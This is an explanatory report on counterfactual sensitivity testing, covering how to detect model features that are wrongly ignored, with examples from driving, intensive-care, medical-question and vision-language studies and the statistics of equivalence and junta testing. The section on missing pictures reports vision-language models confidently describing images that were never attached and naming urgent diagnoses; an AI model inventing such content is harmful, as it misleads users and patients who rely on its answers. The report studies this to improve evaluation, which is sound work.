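# Detecting what a model wrongly ignores through counterfactual sensitivity testing

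## What it means for a model to ignore something it should use

Counterfactual sensitivity testing checks whether a machine-learning model uses the information it should. A tester changes one part of an input, leaves the rest alone, and compares the model's outputs before and after. The original and changed inputs form a *counterfactual pair*. Testers have made such comparisons with photographs, road scenes, patient records, customer dialogues and written instructions for robots.

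A model can go wrong in two ways when its input changes. It can react to an irrelevant change, for instance by giving a new answer to a maths problem because the child in the problem has a new name. A feature that affects the output but should not is called a *spurious dependency*. The model can also fail to react to a change that should have altered its answer. This happens when it has a *missing dependency*, meaning that a feature that should affect the output has no effect or too little. A feature is any part or property of the input, such as a word, the colour of a traffic light or a blood-sugar reading.

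The type of edit determines which fault a pair can reveal. An *answer-changing edit* changes the correct output, while an *answer-preserving edit* leaves it the same. Niu and Bansal (2018) made the same distinction in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, calling the two types "Should-Change" and "Should-Not-Change". Rewriting "She bought a bike" as "She purchased a bicycle" should not change a system's reply. Rewriting "I want some coffee" as "I don't want some coffee" should change it, and a system that offers to bring the coffee both times has ignored the negation.

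| | The output changes | The output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **The correct answer changes** | Appropriate, if the new output is the new correct answer | Undersensitivity, the sign of a missing dependency |
| **The correct answer stays the same** | Oversensitivity, the sign of a spurious dependency | Appropriate, if the output was correct to begin with |

Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, and let o(x) be the correct output. The model is undersensitive on a pair (x, x′) if f(x) = f(x′) but o(x) ≠ o(x′). Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) gave essentially this definition for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Some papers call undersensitivity "excessive invariance" or "low responsiveness".

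The two "appropriate" cells have conditions because a model can change its output when it should and still be wrong. *FESTA* (2025), which estimates how far to trust the answers of models that take images or sound as well as text, says that an ideal model is stable under equivalent inputs and sensitive to contrary ones, but that a model with both properties is not necessarily ideal. For example, a model that answered every yes-or-no question incorrectly would pass both checks.

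A model can also be partly insensitive to a feature. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested models that use 48 hours of intensive-care data to estimate how likely a patient is to die in hospital. They took the records of real survivors with normal vital signs, replaced one vital sign with dangerous values and left the other measurements unchanged. One neural network's estimate hardly changed when the glucose level became abnormal, which is close to total insensitivity. The same network did raise its estimate for very rapid breathing, to 0.05 on average, but the threshold for a high-risk prediction was 0.22, so a doctor would have seen no warning. A test that checked only whether the estimate changed would miss this partial insensitivity, while a test that checked for a high-risk prediction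 would catch it. A model may also respond to only part of a feature's range. A much simpler statistical model in the study reacted to either dangerously high or dangerously low values of each vital sign, but never to both.

Reacting to a feature in the wrong direction is different from ignoring it. A second network in the same study received scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's eye, movement and speech responses. A lower total means a worse injury, but the network rated a patient with a total of 7 as much more likely to survive than one with a total of 9. It uses the feature but gets the relationship backwards in that range, and a tester who checks only whether the output changed would miss the error.

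A changed output also proves little by itself, because some models change their answers after edits that shouldn't matter. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) swapped names and rewrote number formats in 677 school maths problems, and three open language models changed their answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of them. A model this unstable will also change its answer after many edits that do alter the correct answer, whether or not it has taken the edit into account. The benchmark *DERELAB* (2026) compares the two reactions by dividing the shift in a model's confidence after relevant updates to a problem by the shift after irrelevant ones. On easy problems, the ratio for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, was 0.68, so relevant updates shifted its confidence less than irrelevant ones did. The ratio for GPT-5.1 was 1.29.

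### A red light and a stopped car

In an invented example, a driving model must choose whether to stop or drive on in each of 1,000 photographs of red lights. The correct answer is always "stop". In 970 of the photographs, a stopped car is directly ahead, and in the other 30 the road is empty. Suppose the model's only rule is to stop if there is a stopped car ahead and otherwise drive on. It gets 970 photographs right and scores 97%.

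If we make a second version of each of the 30 empty roads, with the light green and everything else unchanged, the correct answer changes from "stop" to "drive". The model never used the light and scored 97% by relying on the other cars, so it outputs "drive" for both versions of all 30.

The light has to be edited on an empty road. Behind a stopped car, the right action is to stop whether the light is red or green, so a model that reads the light perfectly would give the same outputs as one that ignores it. If the stopped car is instead removed while the light stays red, the correct answer remains "stop", but the model switches to "drive". The model is undersensitive to the light and oversensitive to the car because its one rule is to stop only when there is a stopped car ahead.

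Accuracy on the original photographs is a poor guide to whether a model uses the light. A model that reads the light correctly scores 100%, only three points more than the car-reader. A model that outputs "stop" for every photograph also scores 100%, though it ignores the light as completely as the car-reader does. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions would not help, because the car-reader would still score 97%. On the 60 photographs in the edited pairs, both faulty models score 50%, and neither gets both photographs in any pair right.

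LMDrive, an autopilot built around a language model, also ran a red light in simulator tests for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025). The light stayed red and applied only to LMDrive, which crossed the junction from a standstill. A violation like this does not show whether the light had no influence or too little. To find out, the tester needs to run the same scenario with a green light.

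de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the same trap with a dashboard. A network learns to drive by copying a human driver, and its camera image includes a lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the lamp is lit. That fits the recordings very well and fails on the road, where the network should have been looking at the pedestrian. The measurements that they reproduce from earlier work by other researchers point the same way. In a near-photorealistic driving game, a network that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one that did not, yet it had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38 on average, with a wide spread in both figures).

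Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data, so a cue that stands in for the right feature in training also does so in testing. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could solve the task using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position (each shape always appeared in the same two corners). No test on similar pictures can show which rule it uses. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that even models from the same training procedure, differing only in their random starting point, can have equal test scores but behave differently on inputs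 designed to probe them.

### Where the standard comes from

The test with the green light works only because somebody decided beforehand that the light should matter. That decision can't come from the model or its training data. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", even in the example with stars and moons. D'Amour and colleagues ask developers to write the decision down as a "contract", an explicit statement of how the model should behave. Tests on matched inputs can then show that the model violates it.

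The grounds for such a contract differ from case to case. Logic determines how "don't" changes a request for coffee, and arithmetic determines how a new number changes a sum. Physics prevents a car from passing through the one in front, and the law requires it to wait at a red light even on an empty road. Whether a difference between two people should change how a system treats them is often a question of values, which measurement can't settle. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024) surveys how researchers decide which correlations a model may use and identifies four standards: relevance to the task, whether the correlation holds on new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it does harm. These standards can conflict. For example, a postcode may reliably predict loan defaults and still be something a lender should not use.

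Expert standards also have weaknesses. Two doctors directly assessed 18 of the Pias study's synthetic intensive-care cases. The other 177,489 labels came from published ranges, and a patient whose vital signs stayed in a critical range was assigned to the "death" class. A doctor might well dispute that rule when only glucose is critical, but would be unlikely to dispute that a model's estimate should change at least somewhat.

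Someone has to judge whether a change to the input should change the answer, because the size of the change is not a reliable guide. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5. The paper also proves that finding a distance measure that always places inputs with the same answer closer together than inputs with different answers is as hard as the original task, because anyone with such a measure could label a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

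Having a language model write the edits is risky too. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models wrote 900 edits to clinical questions, each meant to change the correct answer while altering the question as little as possible. Only 228 (25.3%) were valid. Another 385 were medically reasonable but did not change the correct answer. A tester who used those 385 without checking them would wrongly label a model undersensitive when it correctly kept its answer.

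### Undersensitivity as a fault of its own

Early work on adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail, dealt almost entirely with oversensitivity, such as a classifier changing its output when invisible noise is added to a photograph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, contrasted "overly sensitive" models with "overly stable" ones. They added to a paragraph a sentence that resembled the question without answering it, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. By the two-by-two table above, this is oversensitivity, because the outputs changed while the correct answer stayed the same. Jia and Liang call it overstability, because the systems treated a sentence about the wrong person or year as if it were about the right one. Both descriptions are fair, because the systems relied on shared words when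 they should have used names and dates. Papers that use these terms do not always say whether they mean the change in output or the missing dependency that caused it.

Niu and Bansal tested for both faults a year later, the same year that Jacobsen and colleagues published their definitions. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues then focused on undersensitivity alone in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (2020).

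Distinguishing undersensitivity from oversensitivity matters in practice because the usual fix for oversensitivity, training a model to keep its answer steady under small changes, does not fix undersensitivity and can make it worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same output for every input. This classifier is perfectly stable, but it misses every edit that should change its answer.

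Tramèr and colleagues found the same effect in serious models. One classifier of handwritten digits was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images if each pixel's brightness changed by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then edited images within that limit so that human judges saw a different digit. The classifier agreed with the judges on 60% of the images edited by a program and 12% of those edited by hand, which is close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Because the guarantee held, the classifier kept its old answer on images that now showed a different digit. More robust models disagreed with the judges more often, though the measurements cover only these simple digits, the one vision task for which anyone had trained such robust models at the time.

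Each kind of edit therefore needs its own training signal. For answer-preserving edits, Niu and Bansal kept the original reply as the target. For answer-changing edits, the model should avoid the original reply, so they added a penalty, max(0, M + log P(t|a) − log P(t|s)), where t is the original reply, s the original input, a the edited input and M a margin of 0.1. The penalty is zero only when the edit lowers the original reply's log probability by at least M. They tried this on a technical support system. Before the extra training, the system's replies to negated messages matched the original reference replies about as well as its replies to unedited messages did (6.06 against 5.94 on a score for technical verbs). Afterwards, the score on negated messages fell to 5.01, as it should, while the score on unedited messages was 6.07.

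## How to show statistically that a response is absent

If a driving model outputs "stop" at a red light and "stop" again after a tester turns the light green, the change made no difference in that scene, but it may in others. To claim that the model ignores lights altogether, the tester has to generalise from the tested scenes to all untested ones.

That takes a measure of how often a feature matters. Theoretical computer scientists use *influence*, the probability that changing one feature of a randomly drawn input changes the output. Alon and Weinstein (2018), in *Local Correction of Juntas*, define it for functions that take a string of bits and return one bit:

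Infᵢ(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ f(x⁽ⁱ⁾)]

Here x is a random string, and x⁽ⁱ⁾ is the same string with bit i flipped. Influence ranges from 0 for a feature that never matters to 1 for one that always matters.

If the model always gives the same output for the same input, one changed output proves that the influence is above zero. Unchanged outputs can only give an upper limit on the influence, at a chosen level of confidence. If the influence is p, the probability that n random pairs all leave the output unchanged is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. The limit is close to 3/n, so after 300 unchanged pairs the influence could still be as high as 1%.

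Suppose a model uses a feature, but the effect shows in only 1% of contexts. A tester who tries 100 random pairs will miss the effect with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reducing that probability below 5% takes at least 299 pairs.

The limit applies only to the mix of inputs that the tester drew from. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the 3/n rule separately to subgroups such as age groups, and the same caution applies to sensitivity tests. If only 30 of 300 road scenes are at night, the limit for night scenes is about 10%.

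Some dependencies are too rare to find with random pairs. Suppose a model brakes only when ten conditions all hold, and each holds independently half the time. Changing one condition matters only when the other nine hold, so its influence is 1/512, and 300 random pairs will probably miss it. Alon and Weinstein use this kind of rule to prove that recovering a function's true value from a slightly corrupted copy can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

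Low influence is also not always a fault. In the 1,000 invented photographs of red lights, turning the light green changes the correct answer only in the 3% that show an empty road. If a tester edits 30 randomly chosen photographs, even a model that reads the light perfectly has about a 40% chance of changing none of its answers.

### Why answer-changing edits are stronger

The tester can do much better with edits that change the correct answer, because a single pair of inputs can then prove an error. If the model gives the same output for both inputs, it must be wrong on at least one of them.

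| | Random pair | Pair with an answer-changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| **The output changes** | The model uses the feature in at least one context | The model reacted, though its new output may be wrong |
| **The output stays the same** | Very weak evidence that the influence is low | At least one of the two outputs is wrong |

Proof that a model ignored a change in one pair doesn't show how common the fault is. The model may miss one traffic light in low sun and read every other light correctly, so the tester needs many pairs in which the edit changes the correct answer. By the 3/n rule, a model that answers all 300 test pairs correctly may still fail on up to 1% of such pairs. The proof also requires a valid edit, and only a quarter of the clinical edits in *Beyond Accuracy* were valid.

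Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful outputs from an AI model. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, that result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harm is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so the test separates those two rates well. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A more discriminating test needs far fewer trials. If a procedure elicits harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single trial without harmful output is nine times as likely with a safe model. Equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them when the rates being compared are 0.05% and 0.1%.

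Edits that change the correct answer can likewise distinguish a model that uses the feature from one that ignores it with only a handful of pairs, because a model that uses the feature should change its output on most of them and one that ignores it should change on few.

### Finding which of many features matter

A patient record may contain hundreds of features, and a tester may not know in advance which ones a model uses. Research on *junta testing* offers an efficient way to search. A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its inputs, however many it has. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Distribution-free Junta Testing*, give a simple algorithm that checks whether a function is a k-junta by changing features in groups:

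1. Draw an input and change a random half of the features not yet known to matter.
2. If the output stays the same, start again with a new input and a new group.
3. If the output changes, go back to the original input and change only half of the group. If the output differs from the original, keep searching in that half. If it doesn't, leave those changes in place and search in the other half.
4. Continue until two inputs differ in a single feature and have different outputs. Add that feature to the list and return to step 1.

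With 1,000 features, a successful group contains about 500, and halving it nine times leaves a single feature. Editing features one at a time would take 1,000 queries for the same input.

The algorithm rejects the claim that the function is a k-junta only when it has listed more than k features, each shown by a pair of inputs to affect the output. It therefore never rejects a true k-junta. Chen and colleagues prove that if the function differs from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of inputs, each round finds a new feature with probability at least ε/2 until the list has more than k features. They allow 8(k + 1)/ε rounds, which is 480 for k = 5 and ε = 0.1.

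The model uses every feature on the list, but it may also use features that are missing from it. To bound the chance of missing a relevant feature, Alon and Weinstein have to assume that every relevant feature has an influence of at least 1/50. They divide the features at random into 3k groups and test each group with 100 log₂ k + 500 random pairs. For k = 8, that means 24 groups and 800 pairs per group, and the chance of wrongly dismissing any group that contains a relevant feature is at most 1%. Almost all randomly chosen k-juntas meet the assumption, but trained models are not chosen at random, and a rule that needs many conditions at once violates it badly.

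Changing half of a patient's measurements at random may produce a record that no real patient could have, and a model's response to such a record may have little relation to its behaviour in a hospital.

The group method does solve a problem with single edits. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a driving benchmark, describes two pedestrians who both block a car's path. Removing either one changes nothing because the other is still in the way, so a tester who removes them one at a time could conclude that the model ignores both.

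Removing both pedestrians makes the model drive on. The halving step then finds a cause by comparing this scene with one where only the left pedestrian is removed and the model still stops. The two scenes differ only in the right pedestrian, so the model must be using that pedestrian. Removing the right pedestrian first would show the same for the left one.

The same thing can happen in a patient record with two alarming readings, either of which justifies a warning. Pias and colleagues avoided it in their intensive-care tests by starting with patients whose vital signs were all normal and changing one vital sign to a dangerous value.

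### When any rewording changes the answer

A changed output often doesn't prove that a language model used the edited feature, although this report has treated it as proof so far. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Even without that randomness, editing a text changes its wording as well as its meaning, and the model may be reacting to the wording.

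In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped all the gendered words in 919 diagnosis questions from medical exams. They had left out questions in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. An 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions, which looks like a clear case of a model using gender when it should not.

Another model then paraphrased one sentence of each original question, changing about the same share of the text as the gender swap had. The answers changed on 14.1% of the questions, which was not significantly different from the rate after the gender swap (p = 0.27). A larger model with 70 billion parameters did react slightly more to gender, changing 7.4% of its answers after the swaps and 6.0% after the paraphrases (p = 0.04).

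The paraphrase has to change as much text as the edit does, because paraphrasing more text changes more answers. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the text in patient descriptions, a small Llama model changed 6% of its answers to a question about managing the illness at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. A paraphrase that changes more text than the edit would therefore make the edit's effect seem too small, and one that changes less would make it seem too large.

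They applied this baseline to an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had concluded that patients' gender and writing style sway models' treatment decisions. They used 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions, four kinds of edit, two Llama models and five measures of change. The edits had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases in only 5 of the resulting 120 comparisons. All 5 involved the smaller model and descriptions rewritten in colourful language. Even these results need some caution, because few of the paraphrases changed as much text as the colourful rewrites did.

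Repeating the unchanged prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did, but only 2 of those 14 also showed a larger change than paraphrasing produced on any measure. Yang and colleagues point out that the two controls used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2.

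A baseline this demanding might hide real effects, so they ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the baseline. For a negative control, they asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age. Four of the five measures showed no effect in the smaller model, and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046). The positive control matters most in a search for missing dependencies, because without it a tester who sees no response can't tell whether the model ignored the feature or the test was too weak to detect a response.

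These experiments looked for a spurious dependency, but the same noise can also make a model seem to respond to a feature it ignores. If a model changes its answer after 15% of edits that change the correct answer and after 14% of paraphrases of the same length, it may not be responding to the feature at all.

Counting only changes to the new correct answer, rather than all changes, removes much of this noise. On a question with four options, a random change can switch to any of the other three. If these changes were spread evenly, a noise level of 14% would produce the new correct answer less than 5% of the time.

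### Responses too small to change a decision

The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the model's chosen answer changes, can also miss a response. If an edit lowers a model's probability for "yes" from 95% to 85%, the model still answers "yes" and the flip rate records nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the probabilities directly. One of their measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For the probabilities P before the edit and Q after it, with M their average, it is

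JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when nothing changes and 1 when the two distributions have no answer in common. For the drop from 95% to 85%, it is about 0.02.

They compared the measures in a simulation, where they could set the true size of the effect. They started from the models' real probabilities, added random noise to represent ordinary rewording and a further random shift to represent the feature, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. At moderate effect sizes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence detected the feature reliably, while the flip rate detected it hardly more often than the 5% expected by chance. When there was no true effect, the tests gave a false positive 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

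Yang and colleagues gave models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked for each person's profession and swapped the gendered words. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in the model Qwen3-32B. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "professor" divided by that of "nurse". A shift of 0.5 would lower an undecided model's probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But Qwen3-32B was rarely undecided, and its log-odds varied across biographies with a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so the shift almost never changed its answer. Swapping the gendered words flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

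With 4,472 biographies, that difference was still statistically significant. On a separate set of 1,724, the flip rate no longer showed a significant effect in the smaller Qwen3-8B (p = 0.09), although the shift in log-odds was as large as before and clearly detectable.

A tester who saw only the flip rate could therefore report a missing dependency when the model does respond, but weakly. Whether a weak response is good enough depends on what the model is for. A developer trying to repair the intensive-care network that reacted too weakly to rapid breathing would want to know that it had detected the signal, but for a doctor who gets no warning, the result is the same as if the network had missed it. It makes sense to report both the change in probabilities and the change in decisions.

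Measures of probability can't be used on some commercial models, because their makers don't give outsiders access to the probabilities. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also measures only the size of a change in probabilities, not its direction. Yang and colleagues re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, and found that describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average in the larger Llama model. None of the 14 demographic changes they tried had a significantly larger effect than paraphrases, but these tests compared only the size of the changes. If the demographic edit mostly raised the log-odds while the paraphrases raised and lowered them equally, the sizes could match even though only the demographic edit showed a consistent bias. In the biographies, a measure of direction gave the clearest result.

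### Showing that a response is too small to matter

A non-significant difference does not show that there is no effect, because the sample may be too small to detect a real one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them that conclusion was based on a non-significant result. No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is smaller than a stated amount.

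The tester first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter. An *equivalence test* then consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out a true effect above the margin, and the other tries to rule out an effect equally large in the opposite direction. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval fits entirely inside it. Combined with an ordinary test for a difference from zero, there are four possible results:

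| | The interval fits inside the margin | The interval extends beyond the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Significantly different from zero** | There is a response, but it is too small to matter | There is a response, and it may be large enough to matter |
| **Not significantly different from zero** | Any response is too small to matter | Undecided |

*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, has examples of a real difference inside the margin. Four of the 12 models compared did detectably better in one language than in the other, but by at most 4.8 percentage points, within the margin of 10. With a margin of 3, nobody could have concluded that those four models performed equivalently in the two languages.

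The medical questions in the study by Yang and colleagues belong in the "undecided" cell for any margin much below 3 percentage points. Gender swaps changed answers 0.8 points more often than paraphrases did, and the reported p-value implies a 90% interval of roughly −1 to +3 points. That interval excludes a difference of 5 points but not one of 2. Yang and colleagues say that their null results mean "indistinguishable from paraphrasing" and not necessarily "absent".

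How many questions would settle it? Adapting the formula in Lakens to paired yes-or-no results gives approximately

n = p_d (z_α + z_{β/2})² / m²

where m is the margin, p_d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two edits changes the answer, α is the error rate of each one-sided test and β is the chance of missing a true equivalence. The z terms are the matching cut-off points of the normal distribution. For α = 5% and β = 20%, the squared bracket is about 8.6. The p-value suggests that p_d was around 15%, so a margin of 2 points would need about 3,200 questions, more than three times as many as they had. Halving the margin would quadruple the number. All this assumes that the true difference is zero, and any real difference would raise the requirement further.

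*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) includes tables of such sample sizes for checking whether a compressed model still performs like the original. The sample sizes are too small because the tables use β where the formula in Lakens has β/2. A test of the stated size would confirm a true equivalence about 60% of the time instead of the intended 80%.

Singh also shows why a tester should compare answers pair by pair. Two compressed versions of one model scored 74.28% and 73.70% on the same 1,000 maths problems, averaged over five runs. Between the first version and the second, 9.12% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.54% went from wrong to right, so the averages differed by only 0.58 points. Comparing only average accuracy before and after an edit can miss a response in the same way.

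A tester could make almost any two results count as equivalent by choosing a wide enough margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, avoids having to choose a margin by reporting the smallest one the data would support. For the gender swaps, that would be about 3 points. The 3/n rule works the same way. After 300 unchanged random pairs, the smallest influence a tester can rule out is about 1%.

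Someone still has to decide whether that is small enough. In medicine, the decision can be based on what patients report. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a margin of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale for lower back pain, the point at which patients say they feel "slightly better". Without such a guide, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. That is reasonable for exploratory research but a poor rule for a safety test, because a tester with a smaller budget would get a wider margin. For a driving model's response to red lights, the margin should be based on how many missed lights would be tolerable on the road.

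## Taking the input away, at test time or in training

*Input ablation* is a cruder test than editing one feature. The tester removes a whole part of the input, such as the picture that goes with a question, and measures the model's *blind accuracy*, which is its accuracy using only the rest. The test takes little work because the questions and their correct answers stay the same, so nobody has to write or check edits.

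High blind accuracy proves that the rest of the input is enough to reach that score, but not that the model ignores the missing part when it is there. Suppose a tester paints out the light in each of the 1,000 invented photographs of red lights. The model that stops only behind a stopped car still scores 97%. A second model, which obeys the light when one is visible and otherwise stops only behind a stopped car, also scores 97%, even though it would never run a visible red light.

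A drop in accuracy without the pictures shows that the model used them for some questions. If accuracy falls from 70% to 45%, at least 25% of the answers must have changed from right to wrong, so the pictures mattered for at least that many questions. The share that changed from right to wrong could be as high as 55%, because up to 30% of the answers may have changed from wrong to right. Finding the exact share requires comparing the answers question by question.

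### Answering questions about missing pictures

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on four leading vision-language models of 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers removed the images and videos from six benchmarks, three general and three medical, left the questions unchanged and did not mention that anything was missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

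The models rarely pointed out that the picture was missing. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about pictures they had not attached. The models described details of these pictures, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators often add to a prompt, most models did so 90–100% of the time. When asked for diagnoses from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma, so a patient whose photograph failed to upload could still get a diagnosis.

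Allowing models to answer "unknown" may not stop them from guessing when the image is missing. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) added "unknown" as a possible answer for seven open models. With no image, six almost never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Two of those six were able to use the option, since they chose it for about 80% of pictures that were mostly noise.

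The wording of a blind test affects its result. Evaluators often tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower with that instruction than when the image was left out without notice, on all three benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues compared the two. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, accuracy was higher without the notice in 23 categories, lower in 5 and the same in 2. Evaluators who ask for guesses will therefore tend to underestimate how many questions the model can answer from the text.

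Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model draws on hidden patterns in the questions only when it behaves as if it had the picture. They inferred this from the scores and did not examine the model's internals. They also found that just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised accuracy considerably, which suggests that the models had learned its patterns, or some of its questions, during training.

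They trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not trained on, the model beat every leading model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

A system can reach the top of the ranking without being given an X-ray, which is strong evidence against the benchmark but not evidence that the other models ignore X-rays. The comparison also favours the text-only model, which was trained on more than half a million questions from the same source.

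Asadi and colleagues propose discarding every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Both figures make the benchmark look worse than it is. With five options per question, three models guessing independently at random would get at least one correct answer on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the filter would discard about half of even a perfect benchmark.

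The filter also keeps exactly the questions that the models guess wrong when blind, which helps explain how GPT-5.1 could score below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the filtered scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Lucky guesses also inflate the share of accuracy that a model seems to keep. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly with pictures and guesses at random without them. It will score about 50% without the pictures, so it appears to have kept 71% of its accuracy, even though those correct answers are all due to chance. One of the medical benchmarks in *Mirage* consists entirely of yes-or-no questions.

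Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the chance level from both scores:

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

Here a_blind is the accuracy without images, a_image is the accuracy with them, and c is the accuracy expected from random guessing. The value of c is 1/k for a question with k options and 0 for a question with a free-form answer.

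With four options, c is 25%. If a model scores 70% with images and 45% without, the uncorrected ratio is 45/70, or 64%. The corrected ratio is (45 − 25)/(70 − 25) = 20/45, or 44%.

A simple account of guessing justifies the subtraction. If a model answers a share s of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses the rest with chance accuracy c, its overall accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)c, so s = (a − c)/(1 − c). In the example, s is 60% with images and about 27% without, and the second share is again 44% of the first.

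The correction can change how benchmarks compare. Ye and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams. The correction lowered the ratio from 83% to 27% on BLINK but only from 85% to 66% on MathVerse, so the model could do far more of MathVerse than of BLINK without the images.

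The formula also lowers the ratios for the microscopy questions in *Mirage*. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so its ratio falls from 71% to 57%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.2% without images and 68.8% with them, so its ratio falls from 47% to 25%. Images therefore added 36.6 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score, which conflicts with the paper's claim that blind accuracy was greater than the gain from images for every model and benchmark. These blind scores come from the counts for the filtering step, which may have been a separate run.

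The formula has weaknesses. If "yes" is the correct answer to 60% of the questions, a model can score 60% by always answering "yes", so a chance level of 50% is too low. The ratio is also unstable when the model barely beats chance with images. If c is 25%, scores of 30% with images and 27% without give a ratio of 40%, but raising the score without images to 28% would raise the ratio to 60%.

### When removing the pictures costs most of the score

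Some newer benchmarks are much harder to answer blind. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 tasks about everyday pictures and videos, such as judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the best of 25 models, while people scored 93.1%. Without the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6%, or 12% of its original accuracy. It passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three blind attempts, and most of its blind successes were on questions with two possible answers.

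Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, found a similarly large drop in accuracy on older material, using 540 pictures and their questions from 21 public benchmarks. Six open models answered 40–69% of the original questions correctly with the pictures and 5–9% without them.

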